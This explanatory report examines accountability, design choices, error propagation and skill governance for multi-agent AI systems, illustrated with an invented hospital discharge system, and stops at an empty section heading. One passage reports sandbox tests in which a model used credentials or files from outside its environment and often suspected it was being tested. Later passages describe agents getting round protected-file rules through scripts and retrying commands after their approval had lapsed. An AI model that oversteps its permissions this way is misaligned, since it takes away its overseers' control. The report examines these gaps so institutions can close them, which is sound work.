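# Accountability and safety for multi-agent AI systems inside institutions

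## What these systems are and what accountability for them means

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that split a task between them and pass work to one another. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and companies now run such systems on their own records, for jobs that several employees used to handle in turn, such as processing an insurance claim or preparing a patient's discharge papers. The programs look things up, change records and make bookings as well as write text, so a mistake can affect a patient or a customer before anyone at the institution notices it. Somebody then has to explain what went wrong and answer for it, and with several programs and a dozen members of staff involved, it may not be obvious who.

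### Agents, skills and handoffs

A large language model is software that has learned, from enormous amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it produces an answer and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a database search or a booking form, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from workflows, in which software containing a language model follows steps set by its designer. An agent whose first search finds nothing can try a different one. This flexibility makes agents attractive, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

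In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on a shared task and use one another's outputs. Usually an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task and assigns each part to a specialised agent with one role and its own instructions, tools and permissions. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) analysed 138 recorded conference talks by people who build these systems and repeatedly found this arrangement. They acknowledge that such talks favour success stories and vendors, so their study is evidence of what engineers say they build, not a count of the systems in use.

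Agents also need information about how the institution does things. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task; a hospital might have one for formatting discharge letters. The knowledge base is the institution's own documents and records. Before an agent answers or acts, retrieval software searches the knowledge base and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model uses this year's guideline rather than its training data. If the search returns last year's guideline, the model will generally use that just as fluently.

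A handoff is the passing of work or information from one agent to another, and much can go wrong in it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks an office chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a sentence that is accurate but omits where the contractor lives. The booking agent assumes its usual case, an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A structured handoff has fixed fields that software can check for completeness, so an empty departure airport field would stop the booking until somebody filled it in.

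### A hospital discharge system

The following chapters use one invented example to illustrate these ideas. Its numbers are also invented, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

A hospital discharges 200 patients a day. For each patient, an orchestrator directs four agents. One reads the patient's record and identifies what happened during the stay. The medication agent works out which drugs the patient should now take. Another agent writes the letter to the family doctor, and the last books the follow-up appointment. The agents use a skill library, the hospital's clinical guidelines and the patient's record.

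A run is one execution of the system, from the request to the final output or action. Here a run has five steps, one in which the orchestrator divides the task and one for each of the four specialised agents. Three actions in a run could need a person's approval: changing the medication list, sending the letter and making the booking. A day's runs add up to 1,000 steps and 600 such actions.

Suppose doctors stop a blood thinner on the third day of a patient's stay, and the record-reading agent misses the note. Its summary looks complete, so the medication agent keeps the drug on the list, the letter lists it as current, and the family doctor renews it. Every agent after the first does its job properly with the information it receives.

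Hospitals have already tried parts of this kind of system. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which software drafted hospital course summaries every night, producing 1,274 that covered 384 discharges. Physicians used the draft in 57% of cases. The software drafted, cross-checked and added citations, but it only emailed the result to a doctor, who decided what to do with it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where 1,028 staff used an assistant over five months to retrieve information from patient records and internal documents. This system had a knowledge base and retrieval but no handoffs, because there was a single assistant. Oracle (2026) announced in April that clinicians at Southwest General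 in Ohio had generated about 81,800 notes in a year with one of its clinical agents. Oracle, which sells these agents, describes them as working together as a system, but the hospital had deployed the note-writing product.

Outside medicine, Reid and colleagues point to ServiceNow, whose orchestrator coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments, and to a trial at the telecoms firm Telstra in which agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. But when they consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents, with coding the main exception. They consulted a selection of firms, and the field is changing fast, so the finding may soon be out of date. The discharge system is probably a little more advanced than what most hospitals run today.

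### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" is loosely defined. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different conceptions of it across 217 articles on the accountability of charities and similar bodies. A narrow definition is more useful to an institution that has to decide who answers for a wrong prescription.

The standard narrow definition of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Account-giving therefore has three stages: informing, debating and judging. In the blood-thinner case, the actor might be the hospital or the manager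 who runs the discharge system. The forum might be a court, a health inspectorate, a professional tribunal or the hospital's own board, and each would ask for different information and judge it by different standards.

Some scholars would drop the last element and call a relationship accountable if the actor reports and the forum debates. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of consequences, even if the forum imposes none, separates being held to account from volunteering information. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still be very effective at getting a wrong put right.

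Much good practice falls outside this definition. A hospital that publishes a description of its discharge system is being transparent, but no particular forum is examining it. A policy gate, which is software that allows, blocks or holds an agent's action before it takes effect, is a form of control. It may prevent harm altogether without anyone explaining or justifying anything.

Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens thinks the last approach is morally the most adequate. It also needs the best evidence. Agents add contributors who cannot appear before the forum, which is a reason for an institution to name a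 system owner in advance, one person who answers for the system's configuration and conduct. Similarly, in the management responsibility charts that Cranefield and Oren describe, several people may work on an activity but only one is accountable for it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of the system, from auditing, which is something people do. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible (the paper breaks this into five conditions). Auditing is reconstructing and judging events from that evidence. Monitoring is watching the system while it runs, to catch trouble early. If a booking agent makes forty appointments for one patient, an alert about it is monitoring, and working out the cause the following week is auditing.

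Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability requires less than Bovens's. They consider it achieved when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations, even if nobody has to justify their conduct or face consequences. They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from their own definition, but it is a little too strong under Bovens's, because a board can still call the system owner to account for having kept no records. Without those records, though, the board cannot reach a fair judgement about the blood thinner. Records also don't produce accountability by themselves, since a hospital may keep a perfect record that no one ever asks to see.

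Legal liability is the last of the related concepts, and people often confuse it with accountability. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of language-model applications, criticises the literature for treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The two can occur separately. The hospital's insurer could pay the patient without anyone explaining what happened, and a professional tribunal could closely question a doctor who owes the patient no compensation.

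### Why the agent cannot be the one who answers

The record-reading agent caused the mistake. Finding which agent and which step caused a failure is called failure attribution, and it is worth doing. But the agent is a component, and a component cannot be the actor in Bovens's relation, so the agent cannot answer for the mistake.

One obstacle is legal. *Operational Agency* (2026) states that AI is currently treated as property, bears no duties and incurs no direct liability. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal, quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. That was one small claim in one Canadian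 province, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, started from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on English private law. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

Legislatures could change that, but imposing consequences on agents is a deeper problem. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The hospital can delete the record-reading agent and start an identical copy a second later. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the law has nothing to enforce against. They are promoting their own registration scheme, but this part of their argument does not depend on it.

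*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes registering certain AI systems as legal persons and using sanctions that can apply to software itself, such as deactivating an agent when its bank account runs out of money. The proposal is most persuasive for autonomous agents with no identifiable owner. Inside a hospital, every agent has a principal, the person or body on whose authority it acts. The money in the agent's account would belong to the hospital, so the hospital would pay any fine imposed on the agent.

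Cranefield and Oren ask instead whether software agents could take part in giving accounts. In their example, which is set after an earthquake, a human operator asks a rescue robot why its delivery was late, and it cites the route it took and the rule it followed. This seems a sensible way to get information, and a discharge agent might do something similar, provided that someone checks its account against the record. In the example, the robots get new rules as a consequence. When several drones later break down, though, the inquiry finds that the operator had cut back maintenance without consulting a technician. So an agent may help with the informing stage, but the person or institution behind it justifies what was done and bears the consequences.

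### Where one institution's authority ends

All of this is most manageable when one institution is in charge of every agent. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Who governs | In the discharge example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The hospital's orchestrator and its four agents |
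| Federated governance | Several organisations share an agreed set of rules | The hospital's booking agent deals with a clinic's agent under a joint agreement |
| Open environments | No central authority; any common standards are voluntary | A patient's personal AI assistant answers the hospital's messages |

A hospital that buys in technology can still be in the singular tier. Where a vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues regard the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent. In this tier the hospital can set every agent's permissions, prescribe the format of every handoff, read all the logs and switch the whole system off, so it cannot disclaim responsibility for any part of it.

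A system can leave the tier without anyone at the hospital deciding that it should. Suppose the booking agent requests appointments from an outside physiotherapy clinic, where a receptionist reads the requests and replies. The clinic later gives that job to an agent. The hospital has changed none of its software, and its tests still pass, but its agent is now exchanging messages with another agent whose instructions the hospital cannot see and whose mistakes it cannot trace. The same thing happens when a patient lets an AI assistant handle their messages. Reid and colleagues warn that systems built to deal with a human customer or supplier may be in the wrong tier for this reason. The warning fits awkwardly with their statement elsewhere that an organisation enters the higher tiers by choosing to operate there, since in the physiotherapy example only the clinic made a choice.

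A hospital that wants to stay in the first tier therefore needs a list of every point where its agents deal with someone outside, and a way to find out when software replaces a person at one of those points. It can start by asking the clinic to give notice. This is harder with patients, and it may be safer to assume that an agent could have written any message from them.

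## Choosing a design: whether to use several agents and how to connect them

A hospital that governs every agent can also decide how many to use and how they exchange work. The discharge system has an orchestrator and four specialised agents, but a single agent could do the whole job, as could an ordinary program that calls a language model at certain points. The choice affects accuracy and cost, and it determines how much the hospital can control in advance and how much an investigator can reconstruct later.

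### Five designs

In a fixed workflow for discharges, a program would fetch the record, have a model summarise it, have the model draft a medication list from the summary, and so on, always in the same order. The model's text can still be wrong, but nothing happens outside the sequence. In the talks that Su and colleagues analysed, practitioners say that fixed workflows scale well for predictable tasks.

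A single agent receives the whole task and all the tools, and decides what order to work in. It keeps everything it has read in one place, so no information is lost in handoffs. But it needs every permission that any part of the task requires.

With an orchestrator and workers, each worker sees only its own part of the task. Reid and colleagues found that the firms using a similar design for customer service tightly restricted it. Usually only one agent was active at a time, and it passed on the entire original request, sometimes with a fixed set of fields.

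Agents can also deliberate by answering the same question, criticising one another's answers and reaching a final answer by vote or consensus.

In the last design, the agents read and write the same documents instead of sending messages. Reid and colleagues count this as a link between agents, since what one agent writes affects what another does, and they note that assistants working for different employees can already interact this way through calendars and codebases. For example, if the medication agent saves its list in a patient's record and another agent reads it a week later, the two have communicated, even if the design diagram shows no link between them.

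| Design | Control | Traceability | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Strongest, since the designer sets the steps and their order | Easy, since each output belongs to a known step | The steps are predictable |
| One agent | Limits on tools, but not on the order of work | One continuous log, in which causes may be hard to separate | The steps vary and depend closely on one another |
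| Orchestrator and workers | Separate tools and permissions for each worker | Good, if the system saves every assignment and result | The parts are separable or need different permissions |
| Deliberation and voting | Firm over the voting rule, weak over the discussion | Hard, since an answer may have several authors | The agents tend to make different mistakes |
| Shared documents | Only as good as the rules on who may write where | Poor, unless the system records every version and every reading | Many contributors work on one lasting product at different times |

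These ratings are based on how the designs work, not on measurements, and real systems combine designs. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) catalogues 46 smaller patterns that designers can combine. It describes a system as a set of roles, each with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which either software or a person can fill, and it requires every action to be traceable to a responsible party. The medication agent might be obliged to account for every drug the patient took before admission, permitted to draft a list and prohibited from prescribing. Writing this down before building anything takes little effort. The paper demonstrates the method with a case study in matching patients to clinical trials, which shows that the method is workable but not that it prevents harm.

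### Whether extra agents help

The best-known healthcare evidence in favour of several agents comes from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (*npj Health Systems*, 2026), Klang, Omar and colleagues gave language models mixed batches of 5 to 80 small tasks. Each task was to find a research abstract, extract a field from a discharge note, or calculate a dose. They compared a single agent that received the whole batch and all the tools with an orchestrator that sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool.

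With five tasks, the orchestrated system got 90.6% right and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, they got 65.3% and 16.6%. These results pool four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B). Orchestration made no difference to the accuracy of the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, at five tasks, where it scored 96% either way. At 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.4% in the orchestrated system and 33.9% as a single agent, and the single agent used about 65 times as many tokens (the chunks of text by which vendors charge).

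The researchers attribute this to each worker reading only what its own task needs, whereas the single agent has to find the relevant lines among dozens of unrelated jobs. That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "several agents beat one". The tasks didn't depend on one another, so no worker ever relied on another worker's mistake. The study also didn't test a simple program that starts a fresh copy of the single agent for each task, which would probably have captured much of the benefit. For the discharge system, the result is a good reason to give each of the day's 200 patients a separate run, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a run should have four specialised agents.

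The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It used curated data instead of live hospital records, required exact matches to a single correct answer, and did not test summarising or clinical reasoning. The models were already small or old when the study was published. In Mount Sinai's press release, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, one of the researchers says that nobody can trace where a single agent went wrong, while the orchestrator logs every step. But software can log a single agent's tool calls too, so the orchestrator's advantage is that each log entry belongs to one small task.

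*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader experiment, with less favorable results for multi-agent systems. It compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, holding the tools, instructions and computing budget equal. On average, the multi-agent designs did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results varied widely. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, a design that simply joined the workers' outputs together lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%, a relative loss of 70%.

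The logs show that a financial question splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, so three agents can investigate it at once. A single agent crafting a wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, places the blocks and finishes. The multi-agent version had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third do the crafting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar distinction for its own early research system. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, that system beat a single agent by over 90% in internal tests, but Anthropic thought the design was a poor fit for tasks in which every step depends on the others.

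Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but there was an exception: one multi-agent design did slightly better than a single agent on a set of office tasks where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. No hospital would use a discharge agent that failed more than half the time, so any agent good enough to use is already in the range where extra agents add little accuracy. A hospital would then need a different reason to use several, such as preventing the agent that writes letters from booking appointments.

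Their experiment is limited by its fixed budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. Each added agent left fewer tokens for the others, whereas an institution can spend more. An institution can also save money by mixing models. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, having an expensive model plan while cheaper ones do the work gives 96% of the expensive model's performance on a web-research benchmark at 46% of the cost.

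There is no agreed best number of agents either. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ceiling at three or four under their budgets. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on web development tasks, but this does not show that eight agents produce the best work. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. A similar team put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours; an earlier research version of Claude had taken 11 days to do the same.

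These results show that large teams of agents do not always fail because of the volume of messages between them. But they come from work in which software can immediately reject a bad contribution. Faulty code fails its tests, and a proof checker rejects a faulty step. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* mentions that the agents in the operating-system project tested and reviewed code as well as writing it. A hospital has no comparable automatic check for a well-written discharge letter that lists the wrong drug.

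Anthropic's safety results for the same model are reassuring about whether it oversteps its limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. The model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The sandbox figure doesn't measure whether agents pass one another bad information, which they could do while staying within their limits.

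Most steps in a hospital discharge have to happen in order. The letter depends on the medication list, and the list depends on the reading of the record. Only the appointment can be handled in parallel. On this evidence, a hospital should start with a fixed workflow or a single agent per patient, and add more agents only for a reason it can state and test. Su and colleagues found practitioners taking a similar approach, starting with a minimal set of agents and adding more when they could measure a gain.

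### What gets lost between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed study of how these systems break down. They collected traces, which are complete logs of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read 150 of the traces closely and sorted what went wrong into 14 types of failure. The reported agreement between annotators was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' work, then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces.

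| Category | Share of failures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its role, repeats a step or doesn't recognise that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask a question |
| Verification | 23.5% | The system stops too early or checks its work badly |

In one trace, an agent that handled a phone app had learned what format the username needed but did not pass this on. The supervising agent didn't ask, and the system kept trying to log in until the task failed. Verification could also be superficial. A checker approved a chess program because the code compiled, although the program did not follow the rules of chess.

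The percentages are shares of the failures found, not of runs, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often its system will fail. The list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types that match none of the 14. Cemri and colleagues studied research frameworks on set tasks, and a hospital connecting agents to its own software will meet many other kinds of fault. Still, the largest category in their table is mostly about how people specified the system, and a better handoff format will not fix a badly specified role.

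For the 32.3%, the format of the handoff matters a good deal. In the blood-thinner case, the record-reading agent might send the medication agent this:

> 74-year-old man admitted with pneumonia, treated with intravenous antibiotics, recovering well. Has atrial fibrillation and takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Fit for discharge today.

It reads like a competent summary. Nobody could tell from it that doctors stopped the apixaban, a blood thinner, on the third day. A structured handoff for the same drug could look like this:

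| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Agent |
| Taken before admission | Yes | Agent |
| Status at discharge | Continue | Agent |
| Latest entry supporting that status | Admission note, day 1 | Agent |
| Last dose given | Day 3, 08:00 | Software, from the drug chart |
| Day of discharge | Day 7 | Software |
| Unresolved questions | None | Agent |

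The agent has made the same mistake in both versions. A check for completeness alone would pass the second version, because every field is filled in. The dose field, which software copies straight from the drug chart, exposes the error. A simple rule can hold any handoff that marks a drug "continue" when the patient has had no dose for a day, for a doctor to review. The rule will raise some false alarms, for instance when doctors pause a drug for a procedure and mean to restart it.

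Some experimental evidence supports structured handoffs, though it is weaker than it first appears. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) gave 673 multiple-choice questions to chains of three agents. A Planner proposed an answer, an Executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a Critic reviewed the result. Barrak compared a simple chain with one that checked each output and passed it on in a consistent format. The largest gain was on a set of programming questions, where an all-Claude chain's accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. Four other chains gained between 16 and 33 points on the same questions. Gains on a set of logic questions were much smaller, and in some cases a chain got slightly worse.

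Barrak credits the structured handoff for the Claude chain's gain. But the same Claude model got only 54% of those programming questions right when it worked alone, and 96% as the Planner in the structured chain, before any handoff. So most of the gain probably came from how the structured version presented the question or read the answer. The structured chains also cost two to three times as much as single models and were roughly eight to ten times slower. In a hospital, the stronger reason to use structured handoffs is that people can check them and find out later what each agent passed on.

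### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose each of the five steps in a discharge run is right 98% of the time, which sounds respectable. If errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the chance that all five steps are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904.

About 90% of runs are correct, so with 200 patients a day, the hospital sends about 19 people home with a fault somewhere in their discharge. If each step were right 99% of the time, that number would fall only to about 10. Reducing it to one a day would require every step to be right 99.9% of the time.

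If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time and no errors are repaired, between 2% and 10% of runs will be faulty, whether or not the steps fail independently. The figure is 2%, or 4 runs a day, if all five steps always fail on the same difficult patients, and 10%, or 20 a day, if no two steps ever fail on the same patient.

Repair is the more important assumption, and Barrak's experiment measured it directly. The correct answers were known, so Barrak could see after each stage whether an agent had corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

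| Model | Executor: repaired | Executor: spoiled | Critic: repaired | Critic: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

As both Executor and Critic, every model fixed more answers than it spoiled, so the later stages helped somewhat. But the same Claude model that did well as an Executor was a poor Critic, spoiling nearly two right answers for every three wrong ones it fixed. Barrak found that the error rate of the Planner, the first stage, was the best predictor of whether the whole chain would fail. That rate ranged from under 1% to 40%, depending on the model and the questions. These models are now well out of date, and multiple-choice questions are much tidier than patient records, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

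Suppose the hospital adds a checking agent that corrects a third of the faulty discharges but introduces errors into 1% of the sound ones. It fixes about six of the 19 faulty discharges and creates about two new faulty ones, which brings the total down to roughly 15. The hospital would do better to improve the agent that reads the record.

In the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, multi-agent designs had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's error rate, measured by failed tasks. They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These larger figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause.

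### Why agreement between agents proves little

One option is to have two agents read each record and trust the result when they agree. This is more reliable if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. With three wrong options, random picking would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not give better second opinions.

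The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It is not their overall rate of agreement or the share of their agreements that are mistaken, and it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. To illustrate the effect on a second opinion, suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. In the right-hand column, the 60% is measured, but the figure of 50 questions that both models get wrong is hypothetical.

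| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | about 3 | 30 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

An agreed answer is still more likely to be right than one model's answer alone, but the second model now misses 30 of the first model's 100 errors instead of 3. The blood thinner is a harder case because the drug either stays on the list or comes off it, which leaves only one wrong answer. Two agents that are both wrong therefore always agree, and all 50 errors go undetected.

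Adding more voters may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote. Agreement between confident models from rival companies doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is small and exploratory, but the result is consistent with those from larger samples.

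Copies of one agent are likely to be worse still. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in a single specification can appear identically in every agent built from it. Three copies of the record-reading agent, with the same instructions and retrieval software, could all miss the note from day three for the same reason.

Letting the agents talk can turn a disagreement into a false consensus. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents estimating probabilities together. In one case, criticism from the other agents weakened a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases can't show how often deliberation goes wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*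 (2026) can't either, because it classifies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

A hospital that wants a second opinion on the medication list should get it from different evidence. One agent could work from the doctors' notes and another from the drug chart, and each should commit to an answer before seeing the other's. The system should save both first answers and send any disagreement to a reviewer before the agents discuss it. This would have caught the error with the blood thinner, but it won't catch documents that an agent has made up or an error that appears in both sources.

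## Admitting and maintaining reusable skills

The agents in the discharge system share one skill library. A wrong instruction in a skill can do more damage than one bad handoff, because it affects every run that loads the skill, up to 200 a day. Skills are also easy to write and copy, so the hospital has to decide which to admit, who may change them and how to remove them.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

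A skill is a folder of files. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a common format, which Anthropic introduced in 2025 and several other companies' agents can also read. The only required file, SKILL.md, has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The header must include a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. It can also list tools the skill is pre-approved to use, though this field is experimental and works differently in different products. The format doesn't require a version or an owner, so a hospital that wants them has to require them itself.

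Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context window. At first, an agent receives only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. The choice of skill therefore depends heavily on a sentence or two of description. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, warns that a model can choose a skill with too broad a description for tasks meant for another skill, and may miss the right skill when offered too many.

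A skill is a stored procedure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish skills from tools, which perform single operations; from plans, which an agent makes for one task; and from memories of past events. They cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. These results are a good reason to use skills, and to review those that agents write before adding them to the library. But review before use has limits. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, rate skills as only partly verifiable in advance, unlike fixed workflows or tools with strictly defined inputs. Much of the difficulty is that a skill's effect depends on how the model interprets its written instructions.

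### Why loading a skill does not show that the agent followed it

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a skill's stored package, its use in a particular run and the behaviour that results, all of which people tend to call "the skill". In the paper's example, an agent opens a skill for handling PDF files and then a second file about forms. The log proves that the agent read both files, but not that it followed their instructions when processing the PDF.

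Suppose the medication skill instructs the agent to compare every drug with the drug chart. A log entry showing that the agent loaded the skill is no evidence that it made the comparison. A request for the drug chart is better evidence, and a final list that agrees with the chart is better still. But the agent might have checked the chart without the skill, so the hospital would have to run the same cases with and without it to find out whether the skill makes a difference.

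A skill's instructions and permissions can also last for different lengths of time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill for saving changes to code can approve three commands in advance. The approval covers one turn of the conversation, but the instructions can stay in the model's context for longer, so the agent may try the commands again after the approval has expired. Permissions that outlast their instructions would worry me more in a hospital than they do in coding.

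If the hospital gave the agent access to patient records directly, rather than through the skill, the agent keeps that access after the skill is withdrawn.

In Claude Code, the list of approved tools only lets the agent use those tools without asking. The list is easy to mistake for a limit, but the agent can still use other tools under the ordinary rules.

### An architecture for handling skills

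Xia and colleagues reviewed 51 academic papers and the documentation of 36 agent systems. They extracted 342 practices, grouped them into ten recurring patterns, and used these patterns to build a four-layer reference architecture, a general plan of the jobs that any system using skills has to assign to some component. They then rated eight of the 36 systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI, on nine of these jobs.

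| Layer | What it governs | In the discharge system | Ratings showing the job is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Storing skills, distributing them and accepting new versions | The library holds the approved medication skill | 15 of 16 |
| Mediation | Which skills an agent can choose from, and what it loads | The medication agent can see its own skills but not the booking agent's | 16 of 16 |
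| Execution control | Which actions the agent may take, and enforcing the answer | The agent may read the drug chart but not prescribe | 16 of 16 |
| Evidence and feedback | Recording each use, checking it, and repairing or revising the skill | The record links a run to the skill version and to the chart reading | 10 of 24 |

All four layers share both the policies that components consult and the identifiers that connect a skill version to a run, an approval or an action.

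Of the 15 ratings that were partial or not established, 14 were in evidence and feedback. Most products can therefore deliver a skill to an agent and control what the agent does, but have trouble showing afterwards which version it used and whether it followed the instructions. The favourable ratings often depend on optional settings, and only one of the 24 in this layer was unconditional. The ratings are also limited because one author assigned them and the eight systems had helped to shape the architecture. They are based mostly on public documentation, so "not established" may mean that a vendor has not described a feature.

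Xia and colleagues then used the architecture to test two open-source products, and found a gap in each. In Deep Agents, made by LangChain, they set a rule against changing a protected file. The rule worked for the product's file-editing tools, as documented, but a script the agent ran through the command line could still change the file. Requiring approval for every command closed the gap. The skill's own list of approved tools did not affect what Deep Agents allowed, although the same field grants approval in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. A hospital that moves a skill from one product to another therefore has to recheck its permissions.

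The gap in Nous Research's Hermes Agent was in how people approve changes to skills. Hermes can hold a proposed change until a person has previewed and approved it. When the change was a complete rewrite, the preview failed in the same way whether the new file was valid or malformed, but a valid file still went into use once approved. A pharmacist, for example, could approve a new medication skill without seeing its wording. Hermes also recorded the versions before and after the change but did not link them to the proposal or the approval. Both tests used scripted actions on particular software versions, so they show that the gaps existed but not how often an agent would run into them.

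### What surveys of public skills found

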